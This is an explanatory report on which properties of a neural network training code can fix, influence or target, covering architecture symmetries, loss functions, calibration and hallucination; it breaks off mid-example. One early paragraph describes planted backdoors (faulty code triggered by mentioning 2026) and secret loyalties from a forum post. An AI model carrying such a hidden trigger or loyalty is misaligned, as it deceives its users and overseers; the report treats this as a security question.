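# Which properties of a learned model can be controlled through training code alone

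## What is training code, and when does it control a property by itself?

A neural network is a mathematical function with a great many adjustable numbers, called weights. It takes in numbers that represent a text or a picture and outputs other numbers, which may represent a label or the likely next word. To produce the weights, developers write a program, gather data and run the program on the data. The model's properties therefore come from both the program, which one person can read, and the data, which for a large language model nobody could read in a lifetime. This report is about which of those properties a developer can set by changing only the program.

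Knowing which properties training code can control by itself helps researchers decide where to focus their effort. *Optimizers Qualitatively Alter Solutions And We Should Leverage This* (Pascanu, Lyle and colleagues, 2025) argues that researchers mostly judge optimizers, the rules that adjust a model's weights, by how fast they work, and should instead design them to produce particular kinds of model. This is good advice only if code can control the property in question. The question also matters for security, because a company that wants to rule out tampering needs to know whether checking the training code is enough or whether it must also check the data.

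Another property is a model's values, meaning stable dispositions to prefer some outcomes or kinds of conduct across many situations, with no claim about inner experience. The forum post *How Secret Loyalty Differs from Standard Backdoor Threats* distinguishes two things an attacker might plant in a model. In a standard backdoor, the attacker chooses both a trigger and a response, such as faulty code whenever the prompt mentions the year 2026. With a secret loyalty, the attacker chooses only the general goal of advancing somebody's interests, and how the model acts on it varies with the situation. A well-intentioned developer faces the same difficulty as the second attacker, because a disposition such as honesty has to cover cases that nobody listed beforehand.

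### How training works

*microgpt* (Karpathy, 2026) shows the whole process by training a tiny GPT-like language model in about 200 lines of plain Python. The program downloads its training data, a list of 32,000 names, as a separate file, and the trained model generates new names.

The program first creates 4,192 weights, each a random number close to zero. It then goes through a name one character at a time. At each position, the network assigns a probability to every possible next character. The program then computes the loss, which training is meant to reduce, as the average of −log *p* over the name, where *p* is the probability the network gave to the character that came next. A network that gives each correct character a probability of 1 has a loss of zero. There are 27 options (26 letters and a marker for the beginning and end of a name), so a network that gives them all equal probability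 has a loss of log 27, about 3.3.

Next comes the gradient. For every weight, the program works out how fast the loss would change if that weight rose a little. A weight whose increase would raise the loss should go down, and the other way round, so the simplest update is

*w* ← *w* − *ηg*

where *w* is the weight, *g* its gradient and *η* the learning rate, a small number that sets the size of the step. Karpathy uses a more elaborate rule named Adam. It keeps a running average of each weight's gradient and another of the gradient's square, and divides the first by the square root of the second, which evens out the steps between weights with large gradients and weights with small ones.

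The program does this 1,000 times, with one name per step and a learning rate that shrinks from 0.01 towards zero. When the loop ends, the 4,192 numbers are the model. Large language models have billions of weights and take a batch of many examples at each step, but the loop is the same. Karpathy writes in the file that "everything else is just efficiency." The loop also works on data other than names, and readers have made versions of the program that produce guitar melodies and little stories in emoji.

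### The finished weights as a function

Training is a calculation, so the same inputs give the same result. Zhang, Wang and colleagues (2026), in *Relative Generalization Invariance of LLM Pretraining*, write the weights after any number of steps as a deterministic function of three things: the optimizer, the starting weights (which bring the architecture with them) and the stream of training data. Any further randomness can go in as an extra input. For questions about what a developer controls, a slightly different division is handier:

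*W* = *F*(*C*, *D*, *s*)

*W* is the finished weights. *C* is the training code: the architecture (the layout of the network, which determines what functions its weights can express), the loss function, the optimizer, the method for setting the starting weights, and settings such as the learning rate and the number of steps. *D* is the dataset. *s* is the random seed, a number the computer uses to generate every "random" draw in the run.

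Karpathy's seed is 42, and it sits in the program like any other setting. It has its own letter because a developer can choose the number without knowing what effect it will have until the program runs. In *microgpt*, the seed determines both the starting weights and the order of the list of names. Training runs for 1,000 steps at one name each, which covers only about 3% of the list, so the seed also determines which names the network learns from.

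Changing only the code means altering *C* while keeping *D* and *s* the same. We can then compare the two sets of weights or, better, what the two models do. When the results depend heavily on chance, we have to repeat the comparison over many seeds.

### Borderline cases

Many things in a real training run look like code but behave like data. The Open Source Initiative's *Open Source AI Definition 1.0* divides what a developer must share into code, parameters (the weights and related settings), and information about the data. It counts filtering programs, tokenizers, training settings and the architecture as code. This grouping suits the definition's purpose of letting other people rebuild and modify a system, but it doesn't suit the question of control, where a file's format matters less than where its content came from. In most cases, an item belongs with the data if somebody extracted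 its content from examples or from a model that had learned from examples, or if changing the item changes which examples the network learns from.

A tokenizer splits text into pieces and gives each piece a number. *microgpt* collects every distinct character in its file and numbers them in sorted order. This rule is code, but the resulting list is data, because the same lines run on a file of emoji would produce a list of emoji. Tokenizers for large models usually derive their word fragments from counts over a large amount of text, so their rule is also code and their list is also data. A tokenizer whose list was fixed beforehand, such as the 256 possible values of a byte, is entirely code.

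Data order divides in a similar way. A rule such as "shuffle" or "shortest first" is code, though the particular shuffle comes from the seed. An order made by hand, with chosen documents saved for the end, carries information about those documents and counts as data. Zhang and colleagues treat order as part of the data stream in every case, which is simpler but hides this distinction.

Augmentation means training on altered copies of the examples, such as mirrored photographs. A fixed alteration that applies to every example alike is code. Using it still requires an assumption about the subject, namely that the alteration doesn't change the correct label. This is true of a mirrored cat but not of a mirrored *b*, which becomes a *d*. If another model writes the new examples, they are data.

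Filtering rules are hard to classify, but they should count as data, even when a developer puts them inside the training loop as a line that skips certain examples. Two runs with different filters learn from different datasets, so comparing them no longer holds *D* fixed. A filter can also determine a good deal about the finished model, for example by letting through only admiring articles about one politician. The Open Source Initiative somewhat supports this classification by listing the software that creates a dataset separately from the software that trains the system. Still, a simple length filter such as "Drop every document under fifty words" is ordinarily considered a line of code, and nobody needs examples to write it, so calling it code would not be a serious mistake.

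In reinforcement learning, a reward program scores the model's outputs. It is code if a person wrote the scoring rule, and data if the score comes from a model trained on human ratings. A teacher model, which a smaller "student" network learns to imitate, is data because its answers are the student's training examples and its own weights came from training on earlier examples.

The remaining case, pretrained weights, has the largest consequences. Most developers who adapt a language model fine-tune it, which means they load weights from an earlier and much longer run and train a little further. Those weights don't count as code. A random start takes one line of code and a seed, but pretrained weights exist only because somebody trained on an earlier dataset, *D*′, and they include whatever the network learned from it. If a change to the fine-tuning program produces a new property in such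 a model, the property may be partly due to *D*′.

### Why code needs a limit

Training examples have to count as data even when they are written inside the program. Suppose Karpathy had pasted the 32,000 names into the Python file as one long text string and deleted the download. The program would produce the same model with no separate dataset. If the string counted as code, then code could control every property of any model, and there would be no point in asking which properties it can control.

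Competition organizers have faced this problem. OpenAI's *What Parameter Golf taught us* describes a contest to build the best small language model on a fixed dataset. Entrants get ten minutes of training on eight graphics processors, and each entry is limited to 16 MB, including both the model's weights and the training code. A copy of the rules, Mintlify's *What exactly counts toward the 16MB artifact size?*, specifies that the model is measured after compression and that any outside data it needs for evaluation must also fit within the limit. If the limit covered only the weights, an entrant could get around it by moving some of them into the script.

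The same bookkeeping has a theoretical version based on Kolmogorov complexity, which is the length of the shortest program that outputs a given piece of data. *The No Free Lunch Theorem, Kolmogorov Complexity, and the Role of Inductive Biases* (Goldblum, Finzi and colleagues, 2023) uses it to study how far a trained network can compress a dataset's labels. The compressed size includes the bits needed for the network's remaining errors, its weights and the code, so moving content from the weights to the code doesn't change the total. Nobody can compute Kolmogorov complexity in general, so it can't be used to test whether a program has data hidden in it, but it does show why a short program can't hold much of a large and varied dataset.

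The boundary between training code and data is a little blurred. *microgpt* can handle sixteen characters at a time, and the longest name in its dataset has fifteen, according to a comment beside that setting, so whoever chose the number had looked at the data. Nearly every setting in a real program depends on data in a similar way, because developers tune settings by watching how well the model does. But a single setting carries only a few bits of information about the dataset, far fewer than the names themselves. It therefore seems reasonable to count tuned settings as code, but not lists of examples or weights from earlier training.

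### Fix, influence and target

"Control" can mean at least three things, and arguments about whether code controls a property often depend on which one the speaker means.

Training code *fixes* a property if the property holds for any training data. For example, *microgpt* has weights for only sixteen character positions, so the model can never take more than sixteen characters into account, whatever data it is trained on.

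Code *influences* a property if changing the code shifts the property when the data stays the same. For example, a developer can change a spam filter's loss so that it penalizes binning a genuine email ten times as heavily as letting a piece of spam through. Trained on the same mail, the new filter will tend to let more mail through, though how much more depends on the mail. Influence is a weak claim, since almost any code change shifts almost every property a little. It becomes interesting only when we specify the size and direction of the shift.

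Code *targets* a property if the developer can choose the property's content in advance. Suppose a courier company wants to quote arrival times that its parcels meet nine times out of ten. The developer can use a loss that adds 0.9 for every minute a parcel arrives after the estimate and 0.1 for every minute it arrives before. Moving the estimate one minute later then lowers the expected loss by 0.9 times the chance that the parcel is late, and raises it by 0.1 times the chance that it is early. Training pushes the estimate to the point where these balance, which is where the chance of lateness is one in ten. If both weights were 0.5, training would push the estimate toward the median instead. The delivery records are the same in both cases, and none of them contains an example of a cautious estimate. The nine-in-ten rate holds only in-distribution, on deliveries that resemble the recorded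 ones, so it would fail during a postal strike.

A property can fall under two of these headings. Karpathy chose the limit of sixteen, so his code both fixes and targets it. The courier's one-in-ten is a target that the code doesn't fix, because a bad enough dataset would cause the model to miss it.

### Why the data never settle everything

A model is useful for what it does on inputs outside its dataset, and the data alone determine nothing about those inputs. *The no-free-lunch theorems of supervised learning* (Sterkenburg and Grünwald, 2021) illustrates this with bowls of oatmeal. A bowl is hot or cold, bright or dull, and reeking or not, which makes eight kinds. Each kind is either tasty or not, so there are 2⁸ = 256 possible labelings of the eight kinds. Tasting six of them leaves four possible labelings, one for each way of labeling the other two. Whatever a learner predicts for those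 two kinds, it gets both right under one of the four labelings, both wrong under another, and one right under each of the remaining two. Its average accuracy over the four is 50%, the same as random guessing.

Even if all six bowls were disgusting, a learner that predicts the other two are delicious fits the results as well as one that predicts they are disgusting, which is what most people would bet on. More data leaves fewer inputs unobserved, but in any realistic case some remain. Karpathy's file, for example, has 32,000 names, while there are more than 10²¹ possible strings of up to fifteen letters.

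A learner needs some preference, called its inductive bias, among the solutions that fit its data equally well. Mathematical results that support this are called "no-free-lunch" theorems, and the best known come from David Wolpert and Cullen Schaffer in the 1990s. Wolpert concluded from his that every learning algorithm is as good as every other when averaged over all possible worlds. Sterkenburg and Grünwald rightly reject that reading. The average gives equal weight to every conceivable labeling, and in a world drawn that way, past examples carry no information about future ones, so no algorithm can learn anything. They keep a weaker claim that needs no averaging, which is that any learner that works from data only will do badly in some situation where another learner does well.

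Goldblum and colleagues give a reason why this matters less in practice than it might. Data drawn evenly from all possibilities would almost never have a pattern. At most one random string in 512 has a description at least ten bits shorter than itself. Real datasets compress far better, and even those from unrelated fields tend to have simple structure. A learner with a general preference for simple solutions can therefore do well on many of them, which helps explain why one architecture works for text, images and speech. This preference is still a bias, and it would fail on data without simple structure.

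The data alone can't determine what a model predicts for new inputs. In a network that starts from random weights, only the code and the seed can select among the labelings that the data leave open. Some change to the code would therefore have changed the prediction for the untasted bowls. This argument establishes that code has influence, but not that a developer can use it to target a particular prediction. Some learning methods take an explicit list of hypotheses as an input alongside the data, and anyone can see the bias by reading the list. A neural network's bias comes from the architecture, the loss, the optimizer and the starting weights acting together, so even a developer who has written every line of the program may be unable to predict which of the four labelings the network will produce.

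## What do the architecture and the loss function settle whatever the data?

A developer can work out some effects of the architecture and the loss function before training, although a network's inductive bias as a whole is hard to predict.

The architecture fixes a property if the model has it for every setting of the weights. The trained model will then have the property even if the whole dataset contradicts it. Anyone can test for such a property on a network with random weights, since training doesn't change it.

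### Attention and word order

The transformer, the architecture behind most large language models, turns each token (a word or piece of a word) into a list of numbers called a vector. Its layers then mix information between tokens through an operation called attention. From each token's vector, the layer computes three new ones, a query *q*, a key *k* and a value *v*, by multiplying it by three grids of weights. The output for token *i* is

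*o*ᵢ = Σⱼ *a*ᵢⱼ*v*ⱼ, where *a*ᵢⱼ = exp(*q*ᵢ·*k*ⱼ) / Σₘ exp(*q*ᵢ·*k*ₘ)

In words, the layer compares token *i*'s query with every token's key, turns the scores into positive numbers that add up to 1, and uses them to take a weighted average of the values. (Real models also divide the scores by a constant.)

Neither formula includes a token's position in the sentence. In "dog bites man", the output for "bites" is a weighted average of three values, one for each word. In "man bites dog", the same three values get the same weights, and the order of terms doesn't change a sum, so the output for "bites" is identical. The same goes for "dog" and "man". The rest of the layer handles each token separately, so the next layer receives the same three vectors in a different order, and the same holds for every later layer.

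Suppose the network then averages the three final vectors and uses the result to predict whether a person got hurt. It must give both sentences the same answer, no matter how many labeled examples it trains on. If the two sentences appear equally often, one labeled yes and the other no, the best the network can do is predict a 50% probability of yes for both.

Researchers call this property permutation equivariance. Santos-Escriche, Lin and colleagues (2026) point out in *How Do Transformers Learn to Represent Symmetries?* that a transformer without masks or position information has it by construction. It is a serious defect for language, so language models usually add position information to the vectors or the scores, but it is the right property for some other data. In *Does equivariance matter at scale?*, Brehmer, Behrends and colleagues (2024) trained transformers to predict how colliding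 objects move, with each face of an object's surface as one token. They deliberately left out position information because the faces have no natural order.

### Causal masks and limits on the output

Language models that generate text from left to right use a causal mask, which limits the attention sum for token *i* to tokens *j* ≤ *i*. The output for the fifth token therefore can't depend on the sixth, whatever the weights. Without the mask, the network could reach a training loss near zero by copying the next token from its input.

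The mask also restores some information about word order. In "dog bites man", the output for "bites" averages over "dog" and "bites", while in "man bites dog" it averages over "man" and "bites". A transformer with a causal mask can therefore distinguish the two sentences even without added position information.

The last step of a network limits its outputs in a similar way. A language model usually ends with a softmax, which exponentiates a score for each token in the vocabulary and divides each result by their sum. The resulting probabilities are always positive and add up to 1. Apart from rounding, then, no dataset can make the model give a token zero probability, though training can make the probability extremely small.

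Developers can build in much more specific limits. The networks that Brehmer's team trained output one shift and one rotation for each object and apply them to the whole object, so a predicted object can move in the wrong direction but can't bend. Physicists build similar limits into some networks that predict the forces on atoms. *Pushing the limits of unconstrained machine-learned interatomic potentials* (Bigi, Pegolo and colleagues, 2026) describes two designs. In one, the network outputs an energy, and the program computes the forces from how that energy changes as the atoms move. Forces computed this way conserve energy for any weights. In the other, the network outputs the forces directly, which is two to three times faster but doesn't guarantee that energy is conserved.

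### Building in a symmetry

Equivariance has a general definition. A network *f* is equivariant to a transformation *g* if

*f*(*g*·*x*) = *g*·*f*(*x*)

for every input *x*. Transforming the input then transforms the output in the same way. If the output doesn't change at all, so that *f*(*g*·*x*) = *f*(*x*), the network is invariant to *g*.

The best-known example is convolution, which many image networks use. A convolutional layer slides one small filter across the picture and applies the same weights at every location. If a cat moves ten pixels to the right, so does the layer's output, and the network doesn't need to learn separately what cats look like in each corner. This property, called translation equivariance, is guaranteed for the layer but may not hold for the whole network, because picture edges and steps that shrink the image can disrupt it. *The Lie Derivative for Measuring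 Learned Equivariance* (2022) measures how far vision models depart from exact equivariance. An architectural fix called Blur-Pool reduced the error, but by less than a better training recipe, a larger model or a larger dataset could.

The other way to get a symmetry is augmentation, which means training on altered copies of the data. A fixed alteration counts as code, so a developer who wants a model to ignore rotation can use either an equivariant architecture or augmentation. The architecture fixes the property, whereas augmentation only influences it. *The Lie Derivative for Measuring Learned Equivariance* warns that a symmetry learned through augmentation may not hold on inputs far from the training data.

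That warning is more serious for some symmetries than for others. Santos-Escriche and colleagues trained a small transformer to classify three-dimensional shapes, rotating, shifting or rescaling the training examples by small amounts, and then tested it with larger changes. It stayed largely invariant outside its training range, with rescaling the easiest and shifting the hardest. In a separate test, transformations that change angles, such as shearing, required many more altered copies of the training examples, and even then the network was less accurate.

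Building in the wrong symmetry can be worse than building in none. Adly (2026), in *Measuring the Symmetry-Data Exchange Rate*, tested this on networks with 1,185 weights that classified points on a flower-like pattern of alternating petals. One network averaged its output over all the rotations that leave the pattern unchanged. Another averaged over the same number of rotations at the wrong angles, and did worse than a network with no averaging. Adly calls the study exploratory because he chose its main measure after seeing early results, but he is most confident about this finding.

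In the same experiments, augmentation did exactly as well as the built-in symmetry when Adly averaged an ordinary network's outputs over every rotated copy of a point, both during training and at test time. The results matched because the two procedures then amount to the same calculation.

### Does built-in symmetry still pay with plenty of data?

Building a symmetry into a network may be wasted effort if the network can learn it from enough examples. AlphaFold 3, which predicts the structures of proteins and other molecules, dropped its predecessor's exact equivariance. The evidence is mixed on whether this is a good general policy.

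Brehmer's team compared a standard transformer with one that is equivariant to rotations, shifts and reflections. On small datasets the equivariant model was far better, but data augmentation closed the gap when the standard model could make thousands of passes over the data. With practically unlimited data, the equivariant model still had about half the loss at every compute budget they tried. However, these budgets are theoretical counts of arithmetic operations. Training times for two models with the same count could differ by up to a factor of ten, and the equivariant code was less efficient.

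Ngo and Ravanbakhsh (2025), in *Scaling Laws and Symmetry, Evidence from Neural Force Fields*, found that the advantage of building rotational symmetry into a network grows with scale. They trained networks on up to 34 million examples to predict energies and forces in molecules, and fitted the loss *L* to a power law in the amount of computing *C*, *L* = *FC*^(−*γ*). The exponent *γ* was about 0.14 for a network without built-in symmetry and about 0.40 for the most elaborate equivariant one. Ten times as much computing would lower the first network's loss by about 28% and the second's by about 60%.

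Bigi and colleagues reached nearly the opposite conclusion on the same kind of problem. Their network, PET, has no built-in rotational symmetry. On a standard test of identifying stable materials, it scored 0.924, against 0.925 for the best equivariant competitor. On a dataset of small molecules, it beat the equivariant models in most categories. It needed more passes over the data, as one would expect of a network that has to learn rotational symmetry from examples.

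Neither comparison is quite fair. Ngo and Ravanbakhsh had trouble keeping ordinary transformers stable, so they used a simpler network as their unconstrained model, whereas PET contains transformers. A weak baseline may account for some of the widening gap they found. Bigi's team trained PET on the molecules for three times as many passes as the closest competing model, and could only estimate that the two used similar amounts of computing. Most likely, built-in symmetry reduces the data and often the computing needed, but a good unconstrained network can reach similar accuracy with enough training.

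This applies only to symmetries that a network can feasibly learn. Bigi and colleagues estimate how many altered copies of each example a network would need to learn each symmetry. Mirror symmetry takes two copies and rotation takes about 20,000. A large dataset can more or less supply these because similar groups of atoms appear in it at many angles. Learning that the numbering of 30 neighboring atoms doesn't matter would take 30! copies, a number with 33 digits, and learning to ignore position in unlimited space would take infinitely many. PET and nearly all its competitors have these last two symmetries built in.

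Two models with nearly equal scores can differ in what their code fixes. Bigi's team simulated titanium starting from a perfectly symmetrical but unstable arrangement of atoms. In an exactly equivariant model, the forces on such an arrangement cancel, so the atoms stay there whatever data the model was trained on. PET is not quite equivariant, and its simulated atoms moved into a more stable arrangement. Whether this movement is an error or a benefit depends on what the user wants to know.

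Outside physics, the architecture's influence on overall performance also tends to shrink as data grow. *Multimodal Scaling Laws for Task & Data-Optimized Models of Visual Cortex* (Gokce, Tang and Schrimpf, 2026) compared more than 600 vision models by how well their internal activity predicts recordings from human and monkey brains. Differences between types of architecture were large after a little pretraining and much smaller after a lot. Brain prediction is an unusual measure of performance, but *LLMs on the Line* (Mayilvahanan, Wiedemer and colleagues, 2025) reports a similar result for language models using a more ordinary measure, loss. It found that the relation between a model's losses on different texts depends mainly on its pretraining data and very little on its architecture.

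### What an architecture cannot compute

More data can't remove a limit on what a network can express. The easiest such limit to prove concerns memory. A recurrent network reads its input one token at a time and stores everything it retains in a state of fixed size. Jelassi, Brandfonbrener and colleagues proved in *Repeat After Me* (2024) that no such network can reliably copy random strings that contain more information than its state can hold.

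The proof is by counting. A state of 100 bits can take 2¹⁰⁰ different values, and there are about ten times as many possible strings of 22 letters (26²²). Many different strings must therefore leave the network in the same state. From then on it produces the same output for all of them, which can be correct for at most one, so on random strings of 22 letters the network will be wrong at least 90% of the time. This holds for any weights, so no training data could help.

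A transformer avoids the problem because it keeps the keys and values of all earlier tokens, so its memory grows with the input. The paper shows how a transformer with only two layers can copy very long strings. It finds where the last few letters occurred earlier and outputs the letter that came next. This can fail if the same few letters occur twice in the string.

Real recurrent networks have large states, and a state of 1,000 ordinary numbers could in principle hold about 2,000 tokens, so the proof alone doesn't establish that they will fail on texts of normal length. Jelassi and colleagues also ran experiments, in which transformers learned to copy strings of up to 300 letters from about a hundredth as many examples as the best fixed-memory networks needed. After training on strings of up to 50 letters, the fixed-memory models failed almost as soon as the strings got longer, while the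 transformers got worse only gradually. Pretrained fixed-memory language models were also worse than transformers at looking up a number in a phone book given in the prompt, even though they were better at predicting ordinary text. A model with a lower average loss can therefore still be worse at retrieving information from its prompt.

Transformers have a different weakness, which is a kind of problem called state tracking. For example, if a street performer hides a ball under one of five cups and swaps the cups in pairs, finding the ball requires following the swaps in order. A recurrent network can update its state after each swap, but a transformer has to combine all the swaps in a fixed number of layers, however many swaps there are. Merrill, Li and colleagues (2026) explain in *Olmo Hybrid* that, if a standard conjecture in complexity theory is true, no transformer of fixed depth can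 solve the hardest versions of state tracking for inputs of every length. The conjecture, TC⁰ ≠ NC¹, is that circuits with a fixed number of layers can't do everything that circuits can do when their depth grows slowly with the input.

This result is weaker than the one about copying because it depends on the conjecture and doesn't rule out success on short inputs. It also applies only to a single pass through the network. A model that outputs the ball's position after each swap runs the network again for every token and can use its earlier output as memory.

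Very small changes to the code can move these limits. Some recurrent networks update their state by multiplying it by a matrix such as **I** − *β***kk**ᵀ, where **k** is a vector of length 1 and *β* lies between 0 and 1. When **k** = (1, −1)/√2 and *β* reaches 1, the matrix replaces two numbers with their average, so the difference between them is lost. If the programmer writes 2*β* in place of *β*, the matrix instead swaps the two numbers, as the cup game requires. Merrill and colleagues adopt this change from earlier work because it allows the network to track states that it otherwise couldn't.

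They also proved that a hybrid of attention and recurrent layers can solve problems that neither can solve alone. In one such problem, a program repeatedly swaps some variables and then uses one of them to look up an entry in a long list. The network has to follow the swaps, which requires recurrence, and then retrieve the entry, which requires attention. When small networks were trained on this task, only the hybrid stayed accurate as the problems grew, as the theory predicts.

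The effects of these limits can be seen in ordinary text. In *Comparing Transformers and Hybrid Models at the Token Level*, Li and Merrill (2026) compared the probabilities that a transformer and a hybrid of about the same size, trained on closely matched data, gave to each actual next token. The hybrid's probabilities were about 4% higher on average for content words such as nouns and verbs, and about 2% higher for function words such as "of" and "the". Its advantage nearly vanished where the text repeated an earlier phrase, which attention can copy. In artificial tests, the hybrid was better at tracking who had which role, and the transformer was better at closing brackets. The effects in ordinary text are small, and the theory doesn't predict their size.

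### The best answer under each loss

The architecture determines which answers a network can give, and the loss function determines which of them counts as best. For common losses, we can work out that answer exactly. Suppose the same input occurs three times in the data, with targets 0, 0 and 10, and the network has to give one answer for all three.

With squared error, the average loss for an answer *a* is

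[(0 − *a*)² + (0 − *a*)² + (10 − *a*)²] / 3

The slope of this expression is 2*a* − 20/3. It is zero at *a* = 10/3, or about 3.33, which is the mean of the targets. The same calculation gives the mean for any list of numbers.

Absolute error is the unsquared distance between the answer and the target. Slightly raising an answer that lies between 0 and 10 moves it away from the two targets at 0 and toward the one at 10, so the total loss goes up. Lowering it reduces the loss until the answer reaches 0. In general, the median gives the lowest loss because half the targets lie on either side of it. This is the courier's loss from the previous section with equal penalties for early and late parcels.

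For log loss, the network gives a probability to each possible target. If it gives *p* to 10 and 1 − *p* to 0, the average loss is

−(2/3) log(1 − *p*) − (1/3) log *p*

The slope is (2/3)/(1 − *p*) − (1/3)/*p*, which is zero when 2*p* = 1 − *p*. The best value of *p* is therefore one third, which leaves two thirds for 0, and these probabilities match the frequencies in the data.

| Loss | Best answer for 0, 0, 10 | Best answer for 0, 0, 100 |
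|---|---|---|
| Squared error | 3.33 | 33.3 |
| Absolute error | 0 | 0 |
| Log loss | 2/3 on 0, 1/3 on 10 | 2/3 on 0, 1/3 on 100 |

A developer can switch between these answers by changing one line of code. Suppose a tree has fallen across the middle of a road, and a car company records that 49.5% of drivers steer left around it, 49.5% steer right and 1% drive straight into it. A network that predicts the steering angle with squared error learns to output the mean, which is straight ahead, into the tree. A network trained with log loss over the three options learns that left and right are equally common and that going straight is rare.

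These results assume that the network can give any answer to any input, that training finds the lowest loss, and that each input appears in the data often enough for frequencies to be meaningful. Most long passages occur only once in a language model's training text, so a model would get the lowest possible loss on that text by memorizing it and giving every recorded next token a probability of 1. Predicting the true frequencies is best only for the average loss over all the text that the same source could have produced. How close a model gets to those frequencies depends on the data, the architecture and the optimizer as well as the loss.

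A loss can also include a term for a property that the architecture could have fixed. Ngo and Ravanbakhsh trained an unconstrained network with an added penalty for bad predictions on randomly rotated molecules. The network used its data slightly more efficiently, but each step took about six times as much compute, and the exponent for compute did not change. The penalty influenced the symmetry but did not give the benefits of building it into the architecture, although the researchers tried only one kind of penalty.

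### Why log loss tends to give calibrated predictions

A model is calibrated if its probabilities match how often the predicted events happen. When a calibrated forecaster gives a 40% chance of rain, it rains about 40% of the time. Calibration is different from accuracy, since a forecaster who gives the yearly average chance of rain every day is calibrated but of little use.

Log loss is a proper loss, meaning that its expected value is lowest when the model gives the true probabilities. Squared error is also proper when the targets are 0 and 1, because the mean of such targets is a probability. *When Does Optimizing a Proper Loss Yield Calibration?* (Błasiok, Gopalan and colleagues, 2023) shows that training with a proper loss doesn't always produce a calibrated model.

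Their counterexample is logistic regression, which fits an S-shaped curve. Half of the examples have the label 0 and are spread evenly between −3 and 1, while the other half have the label 1 and are spread evenly between −1 and 3. The true probability of label 1 is therefore 0% below −1, 50% between −1 and 1, and 100% above 1. An S-shaped curve can't match these steps, and the curve with the lowest log loss is badly calibrated. A constant prediction of 50% would be perfectly calibrated, but its loss is higher.

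Błasiok and colleagues proved that a model must be close to calibrated if no reasonably smooth correction to its predictions would lower the loss much. A correction here changes the predictions using only the predictions themselves. Suppose a model predicts 80% in many cases, and the event happens in only 60% of them. The average log loss in these cases is about 0.78. Replacing every 80% with 60% lowers the loss to about 0.67, and we don't need to know anything else about the cases. Any miscalibrated model can be improved by a correction like this one.

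Logistic regression can't make such corrections, because the shape of its curve is fixed. A deep network usually can, since a few extra layers would be enough, and long training should already have found any easy improvement. This explanation is plausible and fits the history of image classifiers, but it isn't a proof about actual training runs. Earlier classifiers were trained to fit small datasets exactly and were poorly calibrated on new images. A correction that would have lowered their loss on new images wouldn't have lowered it on the training set, so training didn't push the models toward it. Newer models use so much data that their losses on the training set and on new images are nearly the same.

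Language models provide further evidence that log loss can produce calibration in pretraining. *Trained on Tokens, Calibrated on Concepts* (2025) reports tests of models from the Qwen, Gemini, Mistral and Llama families on four datasets. Base models, which have had only pretraining, were reliably calibrated when they answered in a few words or a sentence. Models with post-training weren't, and neither were base models that reasoned step by step before answering. Later training with other objectives can therefore undo the calibration from pretraining.

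### Calibration and hallucination

*Why Language Models Hallucinate* (Kalai and colleagues, 2025) connects calibration to hallucination, the tendency of language models to state falsehoods that sound plausible. It considers a simple correction that multiplies the probability of every fairly likely response by the same number, then rescales all the probabilities to sum to 1. If this correction could lower the loss, training should already have made it, so a base model should end up close to calibrated in this particular sense. The paper also derives a minimum error rate for calibrated models, so a base model that never made errors would have to be badly calibrated.

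Suppose somebody asks a base model for the birthday of a person whom the training text mentions only once, without a date. The model has no reason to prefer one day over another, so if it is calibrated, it spreads its probability over hundreds of dates, and whichever one it generates is almost certainly wrong. The model could write "I don't know", but log loss trains it to do so only as often as people write that in similar places in the training text.

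Kalai's team say that hallucinations are inevitable only for base models, because post-training can use a different objective. They reproduce OpenAI's measurements of GPT-4 on multiple-choice questions, which show that the model was well calibrated before reinforcement learning and less so afterward. The data also matter a good deal. If a person's birthday appears in thousands of documents, little uncertainty about the date remains.

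### Forward and reverse KL divergence

Log loss has another description that explains what it does when a model can't match the data exactly. Let *p* be the true distribution and *q* the model's. The Kullback–Leibler (KL) divergence from *p* to *q* is

KL(*p*‖*q*) = Σ *p*(*x*) log[*p*(*x*)/*q*(*x*)]

The divergence KL(*p*‖*q*) is zero when *p* and *q* are the same and positive otherwise. *Entropy-Aligned Decoding of LMs for Better Writing and Reasoning* (2026) gives the standard identity that the expected log loss equals the entropy of *p* plus this divergence. The entropy measures how unpredictable the data are, and the model can't change it. Lowering the log loss therefore means lowering KL(*p*‖*q*), the forward KL. Swapping *p* and *q* gives the reverse KL, KL(*q*‖*p*).

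A model that can reproduce *p* exactly will minimize both, but they penalize different errors more heavily. In the earlier example of the drivers and the fallen tree, an inflexible model might be able to give only one of two answers. It could spread its probability evenly or put nearly all of it on the left.

| Answer | Left | Straight | Right | Forward KL | Reverse KL |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
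| Even | 33.3% | 33.3% | 33.3% | 0.36 | 0.91 |
| Mostly left | 98% | 1% | 1% | 1.59 | 0.63 |

The forward KL favors the even answer, because the mostly-left answer gives a probability of only 1% to something that half of all drivers do. It rewards covering everything that happens in the data, even if that means including some things that almost never happen. The reverse KL favors the mostly-left answer, which leaves out half the drivers but rarely hits the tree. It rewards staying with outputs that are common in the data, even if that means missing some of them.

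A low log loss doesn't guarantee that a model will write long texts well. *On the Entropy Calibration of Language Models* (2025) describes log loss as a measure of coverage and explains how errors build up. During training, the model predicts the next token of a text that a person wrote. When it generates text, it continues from its own earlier tokens. A slightly odd token makes the following ones a little less predictable, so a model that is very accurate at each step can still drift over a thousand steps.

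Developers can't simply switch to the reverse KL in pretraining. The forward KL needs only samples from *p*, which a dataset provides. The reverse KL needs the probability that *p* assigns to whatever the model writes, and a dataset doesn't give probabilities for text it doesn't contain. Developers therefore mostly use the reverse KL when *p* is itself a model, for instance as a penalty that keeps a fine-tuned model close to the original.

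### The form and the content of an answer

In most of these cases, the code determines the form of the answer and the data supply its content. Log loss makes a model report frequencies, which come from the dataset. If nine in ten documents about the shape of the Earth said that it was flat, a well-calibrated base model would usually say so too. Switching between squared error, absolute error and log loss would not correct that answer.

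The pattern has exceptions. A rotationally symmetric network contains a fact about physics that its developer already knew, and code can just as easily contain a false claim, as Adly's wrong angles show. But a symmetry can be written as a short formula, while most of what a language model has to learn, such as who wrote *Middlemarch*, doesn't follow from any formula. A developer could put it in the code only by writing out each answer.

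## How does the optimizer choose among models that fit the data equally well?

For a given architecture and loss function, many sets of weights usually fit the training data equally well. The optimizer partly determines which of them training produces, as the example of a single café receipt will show.

Suppose the receipt gives a total of £5 for one coffee and two buns. A model has two weights, *w*₁ for the price of a coffee and *w*₂ for the price of a bun, and it fits the receipt exactly if

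*w*₁ + 2*w*₂ = 5

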